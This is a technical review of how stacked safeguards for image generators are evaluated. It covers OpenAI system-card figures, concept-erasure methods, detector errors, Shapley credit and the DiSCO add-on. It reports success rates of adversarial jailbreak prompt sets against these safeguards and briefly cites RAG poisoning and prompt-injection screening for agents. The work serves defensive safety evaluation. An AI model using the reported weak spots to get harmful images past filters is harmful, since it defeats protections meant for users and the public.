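In human red-teaming, where testers tried to defeat the safeguards, adding the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. In automated red-teaming, it removed a fifth of the violations and raised wrongful refusals from 10% to 17%. On the real-world scenarios, it hardly changed either rate. OpenAI did not score the generator without any outer layers, so the effect of the whole stack can't be calculated from its figures.

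OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, fills that gap. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements per image, found that 685 of them (22.0%) did so. OpenAI then checked which of these 685 each layer would have caught:

| Layer | Instant mode: caught of 685 | Thinking mode: caught of 464 |
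|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |

In instant mode, 27 violating images got past both layers, or 0.9% of all those generated. If the two layers missed images independently, about 20 would have got through, so the interaction ratio is 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Even with some overlap in what the layers missed, the prompt layer was well worth having, because it caught 60 of the 87 images that the image layer missed.

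Thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing, works partly as an internal safeguard because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules before any blocking. But the outer layers missed 12.5% of those violating images, compared with 3.9% of the violating images in instant mode. The share of images that broke the rules and got through was therefore almost the same, at 0.84% for thinking mode and 0.87% for instant mode.

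If the training and the outer layers acted independently, the final rate in thinking mode would be about 0.26%, which gives an interaction ratio of 3.2. The most likely reason is that thinking mode removes the blatant violations, which the filters would have caught anyway, and leaves the subtle ones. Grader errors could also contribute. If the grader wrongly flags a fixed number of harmless images as violations, those images make up a larger share of the total when there are fewer violations, so the filters appear to miss more.

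OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers two newer models, Sunburst and Flare, and retests Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. All figures are percentages of prompts.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |

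Both new models produced safe images significantly more often than Images 2.0, but the differences in how many violating images were shown were small enough to be due to chance.

Coverage also varies by category in Sunburst's stack. It blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and showed a violating image for 0.5%. It blocked 10.2% of prompts about wrongdoing and showed a violating image for 2.9%. Even if every blocked request would have produced a violating image, the stack stopped only 78% of violations for wrongdoing, compared with 99% for sexual content.

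Google and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card from June, mentions "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" and gives detailed scores for picture quality, but no rates of harmful images or refusals. The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and the earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025). Users in *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, complain that the filters block ordinary swimwear advertising and even fully clothed people. The complaints show that false refusals happen, but not how often.

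Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports on the FLUX.2 models, which outside testers tried to turn to making sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Fine-tuning before release reduced the number of successful attempts by 77% to 98%. Later tests suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the rest. The company gives failure rates only relative to the worst competing model, so readers cannot tell how often FLUX.2 fails. (Its newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, came out on December 3, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026).)

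The following table sets the disclosures side by side. The companies used different prompts and policies, so the rows do not rank the products.

| Product | Harmful images before outer layers | Harmful images after | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, human red-teaming | Not disclosed | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, instant mode | 22.0% | 0.9% | Not disclosed |
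| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode | 6.7% | 0.8% | Not disclosed |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 Sunburst | Not disclosed | 1.1% | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| FLUX.2 | Relative figures only | "Nearly eliminated" | Not disclosed |

No product has a figure in all three columns. OpenAI published refusal rates in 2025 but not in either of its 2026 cards. In the Images 2.0 test, it reported how the layers performed on the 685 violating images but not on the other 2,427. Results on those would have shown how often the layers block acceptable images. Without them, readers can't tell whether the low rates of harmful images come from better filters or stricter ones.

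### Hosted and downloadable models

Outer layers protect a hosted service because the filters, generator and moderator run on the operator's servers, which users don't control. The operator can also change a filter without retraining the generator. For example, when an expert found that a few pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 might help a novice make dangerous biological or chemical substances, OpenAI wrote a new policy for its moderation model and applied it to every input and output.

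Users of a downloadable model can remove every safeguard outside the weights, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OPSD-Erase*. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its downloadable models, and the licences for the most capable ones require users to run them. A licence gives the company grounds to act against a business that breaks it, but does not ensure that the filter runs on a private computer. The company also acknowledges that it cannot recall every copy of a model if someone finds a weakness after release.

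The right measure of safety is therefore the failure rate of the whole stack for a hosted service, and the failure rate of the generator without outer layers for a downloadable model. If OpenAI released the weights of Images 2.0, the relevant failure rate would be 22.0% in instant mode, not 0.9%. The training behind thinking mode, which made almost no difference to the final rate on OpenAI's own service, would then matter a great deal.

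This is why Zheng and colleagues concentrate on the weights. Their method trains the denoiser on the partly formed images that the edited model produces during sampling, so that the erasure holds in the situations the model will meet. But a determined user can undo even changes to the weights. Zheng and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks they consider because it can in principle restore an erased concept, and Black Forest Labs did not directly measure how well its safeguards survive such changes.

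## How scoring choices change the verdict on a combination

OpenAI tested both of its outer layers on the same 685 images, using one grader. Results for open models are usually harder to compare because each research team picks its own prompts, model files, detector and sampler settings. Any of these choices can make a pair of safeguards look better or worse.

### One safeguard, six failure rates

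ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a useful example because many papers include it. Its reported failure rate on Ring-A-Bell prompts is 53% in Yoon and colleagues, 29% in Ahn and colleagues, 23% in the DiSCO paper, and 75% to 79% in Lee and colleagues. Two newer papers fall within that range. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 50.5%, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured 45.7%.

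One cause is that several prompt lists go by the name Ring-A-Bell. Lee and colleagues used three versions with 95 prompts each, Ahn and colleagues apparently used 79 prompts, and Komaei Koma and colleagues used 200. Yoon and colleagues' table seems to mix two lists. Its rates for the unprotected model and ESD are possible with 142 prompts but not with 79, while SAFREE's rate of 11.4% matches 9 failures out of 79. If so, even safeguards in the same table may have been tested on different prompts.

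The copy of ESD probably differs too. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) has the same Ring-A-Bell rates as Yoon and colleagues for the unprotected model and for two other erasure methods, UCE and RECE, which suggests that both used the same prompts and detector. But its rate for ESD-u is 69.7% (99 failures on 142 prompts), while theirs for "ESD" is 52.8% (75 failures).

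A comparison across five prompt sets also points to the model. The table shows failure rates in percent from two papers.

| Prompt set | ESD, Yoon and colleagues | ESD, Ahn and colleagues | SAFREE, Yoon and colleagues | SAFREE, Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 14.0 | 23.4 | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| P4D | 75.0 | 58.3 | 38.4 | 40.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 52.8 | 29.1 | 11.4 | 16.5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 87.3 | 40.6 | 58.5 | 52.9 |
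| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.1 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 21.1 |

A different detector threshold would move all the rates in the same direction, but ESD's rate is higher in the second paper on I2P and lower on the other four sets. SAFREE's rates change much less on the adversarial sets. On MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE is safer than ESD in the first paper but less safe in the second.

NudeNet's threshold and the sampler may still contribute. Ahn and colleagues do not state the threshold, and they ran each safeguard with the sampler from its original paper where they could. Random starting noise is a less likely cause, because Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 46.0% for ESD with one image per prompt and 45.7% with twenty.

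Researchers therefore can't take a single safeguard's failure rate from one paper and use it to judge a pair in another. ESD with EGLOCE failed on 22.8% of Ring-A-Bell prompts. EGLOCE removed 22% of the failures compared with Ahn and colleagues' own figure for ESD alone. It would seem to have removed 57% compared with Yoon and colleagues' figure, and almost none compared with DiSCO's. The interaction ratio is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline because ESD's rate is in the denominator. Replacing 23% with 79% would turn a ratio of 2 into 0.58.

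### When the detector is wrong

Xiang and colleagues scored the same images with NudeNet, at a confidence threshold of 0.45, and with a stricter test that counts an image as a failure only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. The stricter test does not count bare skin, underwear, male chests, or anatomy obscured by heavy blur or a mosaic.

The stricter test relies mainly on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. One question is whether explicit anatomy is visible, and the other is whether the picture as a whole is a nude. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how strongly LlavaGuard prefers "yes" to "no" on the two questions, and $s$ is NudeNet's highest confidence, an image fails when

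$$m_1 \ge 1.0 \quad\text{and}\quad m_2 \ge 1.64 \quad\text{and}\quad (m_1 \ge 2.5 \ \text{ or }\ s \ge 0.70)$$

Both answers must be a fairly clear yes, and either the first must be a very clear yes or NudeNet must be confident. The table gives failure rates in percent, first by NudeNet and then by the stricter test. VisualErase is Xiang and colleagues' own erasure method, which trains the denoiser on nude pictures paired with clothed versions of the same scenes.

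| Model | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.8 / 70.5 | 70.9 / 34.8 | 100.0 / 39.8 |
| ESD | 50.5 / 20.0 | 13.1 / 0.7 | 76.1 / 5.6 |
| UCE | 29.5 / 8.4 | 32.6 / 6.9 | 78.9 / 7.7 |
| RECE | 10.5 / 0.0 | 22.8 / 4.9 | 63.4 / 2.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.1 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.1 | 23.2 / 0.7 |
| VisualErase | 4.2 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.1 | 30.5 / 0.0 |

ESD leaves about half of the unprotected model's failures on Ring-A-Bell by NudeNet's count, but 28% by the stricter test. For VisualErase, NudeNet flagged 30.5% of the UnlearnDiffAtk cases and 19.5% of the cases in TINA+, which tests whether a model can still produce the concept without a text prompt. The stricter test found no failures in either set. NudeNet's false alarms included male torsos, suits of armour, puppets and blurred patches.

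The zeros need some caution. Xiang and colleagues chose the test's thresholds using 83 labelled images, and the test still missed 4 of the 19 real failures among them. At that miss rate, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% even though the test found no failures in 118 cases. VisualErase also sometimes draws a censor-like blur over the body, which the test counts as a success.

*TEA* (2026), which introduces a method for retraining text encoders, supports the finding that NudeNet flags too much. On the same Ring-A-Bell images from unprotected Flux, NudeNet counted 72.2% as failures and LlavaGuard 46.8%. Some of the images NudeNet flagged after retraining showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs.

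False alarms affect the interaction ratio as well as the failure rates. If a detector misses a share $u$ of the harmful images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true failure rate $q$ appears as

$$\hat{q} = (1-u)\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

Suppose the unprotected model fails on 80% of prompts, each of two safeguards alone on 20%, and the pair on 5%, exactly as independence predicts. With a detector that catches every failure but wrongly flags 10% of harmless images, the measured failure rates would be 82% for the unprotected model, 28% for each safeguard and 14.5% for the pair. The interaction ratio would appear to be 1.5 instead of 1. False alarms make good pairs look redundant because they keep the measured rate up even when few images are harmful.

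Misses alone can distort the ratio if the share the detector misses varies between conditions, as it may. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested prompts from another collection, Six-CD. For the unprotected model, NudeNet flagged 67.5% of images, while human annotators, working with 100 prompts from the collection, found nudity in 90%. For ESD, the figures were 5.3% and 24%. NudeNet's rate was therefore three quarters of the human rate for the original model but less than a quarter of it after erasure, perhaps because the remaining nudity was less obvious. To correct for detector errors, a researcher would have to measure them separately for the unprotected model, each safeguard and the pair.

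### Safe images and irrelevant ones

Kil and colleagues keep ruined images from passing as safe by having a vision-language model sort images into four groups: safe, partial, full and not relevant. "Partial" and "full" describe how much of the harmful content remains. "Not relevant" covers images that no longer show what the prompt asked for.

An invented example shows how much this can matter for a pair. The numbers are images out of 100.

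| Grade | One safeguard | Two safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 50 |
| Partial | 10 | 5 |
| Full | 20 | 5 |
| Not relevant | 5 | 40 |

If a detector flags every partly or fully harmful image as a failure, failures would fall from 30 to 10. Kil and colleagues count the "full" and "not relevant" images as failures, so by their rule failures would rise from 25 to 45. Both results would be correct, but the first measures harm and the second measures whether the generator is still useful. Two safeguards have more chances than one to ruin an image, so a yes-or-no detector is especially likely to overstate how well a pair works.

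The four grades have drawbacks too. Some adversarial prompts are unreadable to people, as Yoon and colleagues note, so it can be hard to say what a relevant image would show. Treating partial nudity as acceptable is a policy choice that would not suit a children's service. Publishing the share of images in each grade would let operators apply their own rule.

### Steering and scoring with the same tool

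A module has an advantage when the same tool both steers and scores it. EGLOCE's gain in CLIP score over SAFREE alone, for example, disappeared when Ahn and colleagues removed the term that rewards CLIP similarity to the prompt.

Ahn and colleagues also ran EGLOCE's updates through the last 20 sampling steps. The CLIP score rose from 30.7 to 33.8, but they describe the images as "visually almost indistinguishable" from those from the shorter schedule. That 3.1-point rise is larger than the 2.8-point loss Yoon and colleagues measured for SLD's strongest preset, which visibly changes images.

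Komaei Koma and colleagues tested whether sharing a detector always helps. Their method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, improves the training of an erased model. At each training step it generates 20 images from different starting noise and gives image $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\bar{a} + \gamma}$$

where $a_i$ is NudeNet's confidence that the image shows nudity, $\bar{a}$ is the average confidence for the 20 images, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training then uses only the four images with the highest weights. Adaptive Noise Sampling is not a second safeguard, but the scoring problem is the same as for an add-on.

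The main experiment scored images with Open-NSFW2, a different detector from the one used in training. A separate test used NudeNet for both training and scoring. The table shows the percentage of images with nudity before and after the change in training, with the relative reduction in brackets. ACE, EAP and RECELER are other erasure methods.

| Erasure method | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | Human annotators |
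|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 5.3 → 2.3 (56%) | 12.8 → 5.0 (61%) | 24.0 → 2.8 (89%) |
| ACE | 5.7 → 0.5 (92%) | 12.3 → 1.5 (88%) | 24.6 → 1.2 (95%) |
| EAP | 9.9 → 6.9 (30%) | 28.6 → 16.0 (44%) | 37.0 → 18.6 (50%) |
| RECELER | 6.3 → 2.6 (59%) | 17.3 → 8.2 (53%) | 33.0 → 21.8 (34%) |

The reductions in the first column are larger than those in the second for ACE and RECELER but smaller for ESD and EAP, which suggests that sharing NudeNet did not inflate the results. One likely reason is that NudeNet only selects and weights the training images. Training does not follow NudeNet's gradient, so it has little opportunity to exploit the detector's quirks. A separate judge matters more for EGLOCE, which follows CLIP's gradient, and for STG, which follows NudeNet's when it targets nudity.

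The human annotations are a reason not to rely on either detector alone. By NudeNet's count, the new training helped RECELER slightly more than ESD, but by the annotators' count, it removed 89% of ESD's failures and only 34% of RECELER's.

### One seed or twenty

Many tests run each prompt with only one seed, the number that determines the starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran 200 Six-CD prompts with one fixed seed and then with 20 random ones. ESD's average failure rate barely changed, from 14.0% with one seed to 12.8% with 20.

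A prompt that passes with one seed can fail with another, so a single pass does not show that the prompt is safe. When the researchers generated new images from the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, nudity appeared in 7% of the images for ESD, 25% for EAP and 31% for SAFREE.

With one seed, the measured gain from an add-on can also depend on very few images. When images were scored with NudeNet, Adaptive Noise Sampling cut ESD's failures from 9 to 3 with one seed and from 212 to 93 with twenty. The second result is much more reliable, although 20 images from one prompt provide less evidence than 20 images from different prompts.

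Users can also rerun a prompt. If a prompt has a probability $p$ of producing a harmful image each time, the probability of at least one in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose one safeguard lowers $p$ to 10% and a pair lowers it to 2%. For one attempt, the pair reduces the risk to a fifth of the single safeguard's. Over 20 attempts, the risk is 88% with the single safeguard and 33% with the pair, a less than threefold difference. A hosted service that limits repeated attempts would keep more of the pair's benefit.

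### Damage that FID and CLIP score miss

FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so a model can score well with attractive pictures of the wrong thing. In Xiang and colleagues' test of erasing Van Gogh's style, the erasure method MACE had a better FID than the original model (12.4 against 14.0) but a much worse CLIP score (23.5 against 26.6).

CLIP score reduces the match between an image and a whole caption to one number, so a picture with three dogs instead of two may score only slightly lower. The measured loss also depends on the captions used. On ordinary COCO captions, Xiang and colleagues found that erasing nudity with ESD lowered the CLIP score by about 4%. Komaei Koma and colleagues found a loss of about 10% on harmless prompts close to the erased concept, such as "a person" in place of "a nude person". The two studies may have used different versions of ESD, but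 the gap suggests that everyday captions understate the damage near the erased concept.

Object recognition can reveal other losses. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased one of ten objects at a time and checked whether a classifier could still recognise the other nine in generated images. The classifier's accuracy on those nine averaged 78.2% with the original model and 70.7% after erasure with ESD. Erasure with ACE did not lower it.

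*Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), an earlier paper by members of the same team, examines how erasure affects composition, specifically counting, spatial relations and attribute binding (giving each object its own colour or other property). A model with good binding can draw a red cup beside a blue plate without swapping the colours. The paper tests erasure methods one at a time, so any conclusion from it about stacks is an inference.

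Stacked safeguards may have trouble with attribute binding, which depends on the vectors that the text encoder produces and on how the denoiser uses them. A text-side safeguard changes the vectors and concept erasure changes how the denoiser uses them, so combining the two could harm binding more than either does alone. The losses in CLIP score roughly added up in Qiu and colleagues' experiment with the Embedding Sanitizer, but that does not show that errors in counting or binding would add up too.

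### What a fair comparison holds constant

The four failure rates in an interaction ratio should come from a single experiment. All four runs need the same:

- prompt list, with its version and length stated
- base model and copy of each safeguard, including the exact weights of any erased model
- sampler, number of steps and guidance scale, even if only one of the safeguards requires a particular sampler
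- seeds, preferably several per prompt
- detector, threshold and list of labels that count as harmful

At least one judge should be a tool that neither safeguard uses for training or steering, and people should check a sample of images from each of the four runs. The quality tests should include prompts close to the blocked content, and prompts that require the generator to count objects, place them correctly and give each one the right attributes.

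Researchers should also publish the result for every prompt, because totals don't show which prompts changed. When Shin and colleagues added SAFREE to one of their DUO models, failures rose from 7 to 15 out of 95 prompts. If the 15 included all of the original 7, SAFREE caused 8 new failures and prevented none, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 128 trials. If the two groups did not overlap, SAFREE caused 15 new failures and prevented 7, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in seven trials.

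## Which safeguard deserves the credit

When a developer adds a module to a generator that already has safeguards and failures drop by half, the drop doesn't isolate the module's own effect, even if both runs use the same prompts, seeds and detector. The size of the drop depends on which safeguards were already running. If the module gave the generator another try, some of the drop might also have come from the extra attempt rather than from anything specific to the module.

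### The same stack, counted in two orders

The credit each safeguard gets can depend on which one is added first, as HiRM and ESD on Flux illustrate. On the first Ring-A-Bell set, Lee and colleagues measured failure rates of 88.42% with neither safeguard, 37.89% with HiRM (the retrained text encoder) alone, 41.05% with ESD alone and 12.63% with both. The table shows how many percentage points each safeguard removes in each order.

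| Order of adding | HiRM removes | ESD removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM, then ESD | 50.5 | 25.3 | 75.8 |
| ESD, then HiRM | 28.4 | 47.4 | 75.8 |

Both rows describe the same finished stack, in which the text encoder always runs before the denoiser. Only the accounting differs.

Developers usually report how much their own module adds to an existing safeguard. If HiRM's and ESD's developers each measured their module as an addition to the other, they would claim 28.4 and 25.3 points, leaving 22.1 points of the combined reduction uncredited. If they each measured it on the unprotected generator instead, their claims would total 97.9 points, more than the generator's original failure rate of 88.4%.

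A safeguard's relative reduction in failures also depends on the order in which safeguards are added. HiRM removes 57% of plain Flux's failures and 69% of those that remain after ESD, so it looks stronger when added second, although it looks weaker when the reduction is measured in percentage points.

### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide the credit. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where, according to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the unique fair division rule. Each module receives its average contribution over all the orders in which a researcher could add the modules. For module $i$ in a stack $N$ of $n$ modules,

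$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,q(S) - q(S \cup \{i\})\,\big]$$

where $S$ is a set of modules already running and $q(S)$ is the failure rate with that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in $S$ come before $i$.

With two modules, both fractions are one half. HiRM's Shapley value is therefore the average of 50.5 and 28.4, or about 39.5 points, and ESD's is the average of 47.4 and 25.3, or about 36.3. The two values add up to the full 75.8 points.

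HiRM's lead is too small to be meaningful. For two safeguards, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between their failure rates when used alone. Here, the two safeguards alone failed on 39 and 36 of 95 prompts, a difference of three. If we treat the four runs as separate samples, each Shapley value has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points.

A larger problem is that the Shapley value doesn't show how two safeguards interact. In each of the three invented pairs below, the generator fails on 80% of prompts with neither safeguard and on 20% with both.

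| Invented pair | Failure rate of each alone | Points removed when added first | Points removed when added second | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 20% | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Additive | 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Useless apart | 80% | 0 | 60 | 30 |

The two pairs have identical Shapley values, but switching off one module leaves protection unchanged in the redundant pair and removes all of it in the "useless apart" pair. The Shapley value splits any interaction equally between the two modules. HiRM and ESD each remove 22.1 points less when added second, so each gets credit for 11.05 points less than it removes alone. Researchers who publish Shapley values should therefore publish the four failure rates as well.

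### Testing every combination

Those four rates form the smallest full factorial test, in which researchers run every combination of modules switched on and off. Each extra module doubles the number of combinations, so $n$ modules require $2^n$ runs:

| Modules | Combinations | Images, with 95 prompts and 20 seeds | Time at 3 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7,600 | 6 hours |
| 3 | 8 | 15,200 | 13 hours |
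| 4 | 16 | 30,400 | 25 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,945,600 | 68 days |

A typical stack has only two or three safeguards, so testing every combination is practical. The usual shortcut is to remove one module at a time from the complete stack, which takes five runs for four modules instead of 16. But *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that this method can't separate a module's own effect from its interactions with other modules.

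That paper instead tests a carefully chosen half of the 16 combinations. Its eight runs separate each module's main effect from the interactions between pairs. However, with four modules A, B, C and D, they can't distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D, so the test can help an operator choose modules but can't show which ones interfere with each other.

A factorial test should also count refusals, as a study of a different kind of AI system shows. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a test of three layers of protection for an assistant that answers questions about UK building rules, with false documents planted among its sources. The test covered all eight combinations of layers, with three runs of each. Six of the seven combinations with at least one layer met the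 target for attack success. But every combination with the layer that checks the finished answer met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by up to 74 points. The paper concludes that the layers interacted too strongly for anyone to isolate the contribution of each.

A factorial test is also of little use if one module already removes every failure. *PACE* (2026), which tests three layers of protection for AI agents in all eight combinations, warns that a failure rate of zero can hide the benefit of another layer. HiRM has this problem on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so combinations that include it there need to be tested on harder prompts.

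### What "switched off" means

Some modules receive only the cases that an earlier one passes to them. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examines such a system, a gateway that screens an AI agent's tool calls for hidden malicious instructions. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. The gateway blocks any that remain unresolved.

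Across 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the researchers did with the cases it would have judged. When they instead left it in place but made it give the same answer every time, they found that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier hardly changed the results. Of the 19 layered defences they reviewed, 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating each part to measure its contribution, and none by fixing a part's answer.

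Image safeguards have the same ambiguity. SafeGuider, for example, repairs only the prompts that its recogniser flags. With the repair step switched off, the system could either refuse those prompts or send them to the generator unchanged. Repair would look harmful to safety compared with refusing the prompts, but helpful compared with sending them unchanged.

### DiSCO: redoing the images that fail

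DiSCO is a good test of these ideas because it acts only after a failure. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, designed it as an add-on for any image generator, with or without other safeguards. It changes nothing inside the generator and works by adding words to the end of the prompt:

1. The generator makes an image, and NudeNet checks it. If NudeNet finds no nudity, the image goes to the user.
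2. If NudeNet flags the image, a language model, Llama 3 8B, proposes possible continuations of the prompt, one token at a time.
3. The generator makes a rough image for each candidate prompt, using only four sampling steps. DiSCO scores these images and keeps the four best candidates.
4. After 12 added tokens, the generator makes a full-quality image from the candidate with the highest score.

The score compares each rough image with pictures that the same system made earlier and that people labelled safe or unsafe, 25 of each:

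$$J = (1-\lambda)\,\overline{\cos}(I, \text{safe}) - \lambda\,\overline{\cos}(I, \text{unsafe})$$

Here $I$ is the image's CLIP embedding, and each $\overline{\cos}$ is its average similarity to eight pictures drawn from that group. The default $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives equal weight to moving towards the safe pictures and away from the unsafe ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over four prompt sets, DiSCO cut attack success by 37.3% on four unprotected generators and by 52.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four different safeguards. The unprotected group includes newer generators, so the fairest comparison uses only Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows attack success in percent, without and with DiSCO.

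| Existing safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 → 73.7 | 67.9 → 46.5 | 76.7 → 50.6 | 34.1 → 14.1 | 67.1 → 46.2 | 31% |
| SLD, strongest preset | 72.6 → 48.4 | 30.9 → 14.4 | 52.5 → 27.7 | 6.7 → 1.5 | 40.7 → 23.0 | 43% |
| SAFREE | 52.6 → 27.0 | 22.2 → 10.7 | 33.6 → 11.5 | 4.9 → 1.3 | 28.3 → 12.6 | 55% |
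| RECE | 3.2 → 0.4 | 11.1 → 4.1 | 32.0 → 10.0 | 4.4 → 1.5 | 12.7 → 4.0 | 68% |
| ESD | 23.2 → 13.0 | 14.8 → 4.5 | 6.2 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 0.6 | 11.7 → 4.8 | 59% |

DiSCO removed a larger fraction of the failures when another safeguard was present. The interaction ratios for the averages range from 0.46 with RECE to 0.82 with SLD, which would normally suggest that the safeguards help each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude this, writing that the effects "compound rather than overlap". In their view, the existing safeguard moves the generator most of the way towards safe images, and DiSCO closes the remaining gap.

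### How much comes from trying again

Because of how the test is designed, DiSCO can't make the result worse. DiSCO redoes only the images that NudeNet flags, and NudeNet also scores the final images. Every unflagged image counts as safe before and after DiSCO runs. A flagged image can become safe or stay unsafe, so the failure rate can only fall or stay the same. A module that added random words would show an improvement too.

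Zhang and colleagues tried this on plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 340 prompts whose first image NudeNet had flagged, so the failure rate started at 100%. The table shows the percentage that still failed after the second attempt. The last two rows use only half of DiSCO's score.

| Added words | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | All 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no search | 88.6 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 51.0 | 73.2 |
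| Full DiSCO | 82.4 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 38.0 | 63.1 |
| Towards safe pictures only | 89.4 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 73.0 |
| Away from unsafe pictures only | 84.7 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 63.8 |

Random words lowered the failure rate by about 27 points and the full method lowered it by 37, so guided search accounts for about 10 of the 37 points. That contribution is probably real, since the spread over three runs gives it a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points. But Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that guided selection, "rather than merely appending tokens", drives the gains, because random words alone eliminated almost half of the failures on P4D.

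Part of the explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of blood pressure, which varies even between readings taken minutes apart. If a clinic treats only people with a very high first reading, their average reading will probably be lower next time even if the treatment does nothing. Without a comparison group, the clinic could mistake the drop for an effect of the treatment. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, give a similar warning about experiments in which people rate the same faces twice.

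For an image generator, the varying quantity is the random starting noise. Let $p$ be the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful image with a new seed. For a group of prompts,

$$P(\text{second image fails} \mid \text{first image failed}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over the group. Unless every failing prompt fails every time, some of the failures will disappear on a second attempt with no help from any module.

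A first safeguard can make this effect much stronger. Suppose an unprotected generator fails 90% of the time on every prompt, and two different safeguards each cut the overall rate to 45%.

| Invented generator | Overall failure rate | Failures that a new seed clears |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, every prompt at 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Every prompt lowered to 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Half the prompts fixed, the rest still at 90% | 45% | 10% |

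If the first safeguard makes every prompt less likely to fail, many of the remaining failures happen by chance, and trying again often fixes them. If it fixes some prompts completely and leaves the others unchanged, trying again is no more likely to fix the remaining failures than it was before.

Real safeguards seem to be closer to the first case. The one-seed and 20-seed totals from Komaei Koma and colleagues allow an estimate of what a new seed does on its own. With ESD, 28 of the 200 prompts failed on the fixed seed and 172 passed. Nudity appeared in 7% of the new images from the 172, or about 241 images. Since there were 510 failures in total, the other 269 came from the 560 new images for the 28 prompts that had failed. A new seed therefore cleared about 52% of ESD's failures. (This assumes that both counts use the same 20 seeds.)

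The next table compares these estimates with DiSCO's results.

| Generator | Failures cleared by a new seed | Failures cleared by DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unprotected | 12% | 31% |
| With SAFREE | 57% | 55% |
| With ESD | 52% | 59% |

The columns show that a new seed alone can produce a large gap between protected and unprotected generators. The same calculation gives 51% for UCE, 49% for MACE and 37% for ACE, but 11% for FMN, an erasure method that barely reduced failures in this test. Because the columns come from different prompts and detectors, DiSCO may still be better than a new seed.

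So DiSCO's relative gain could be larger on protected generators even if the two safeguards don't compound. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that a protected generator needs a smaller push, but a random push might do nearly as well as a guided one. With two other prompt collections, DiSCO's average reductions were also larger on protected generators (80% and 69%) than on unprotected ones (47% and 38%). Regression to the mean could explain that difference too.

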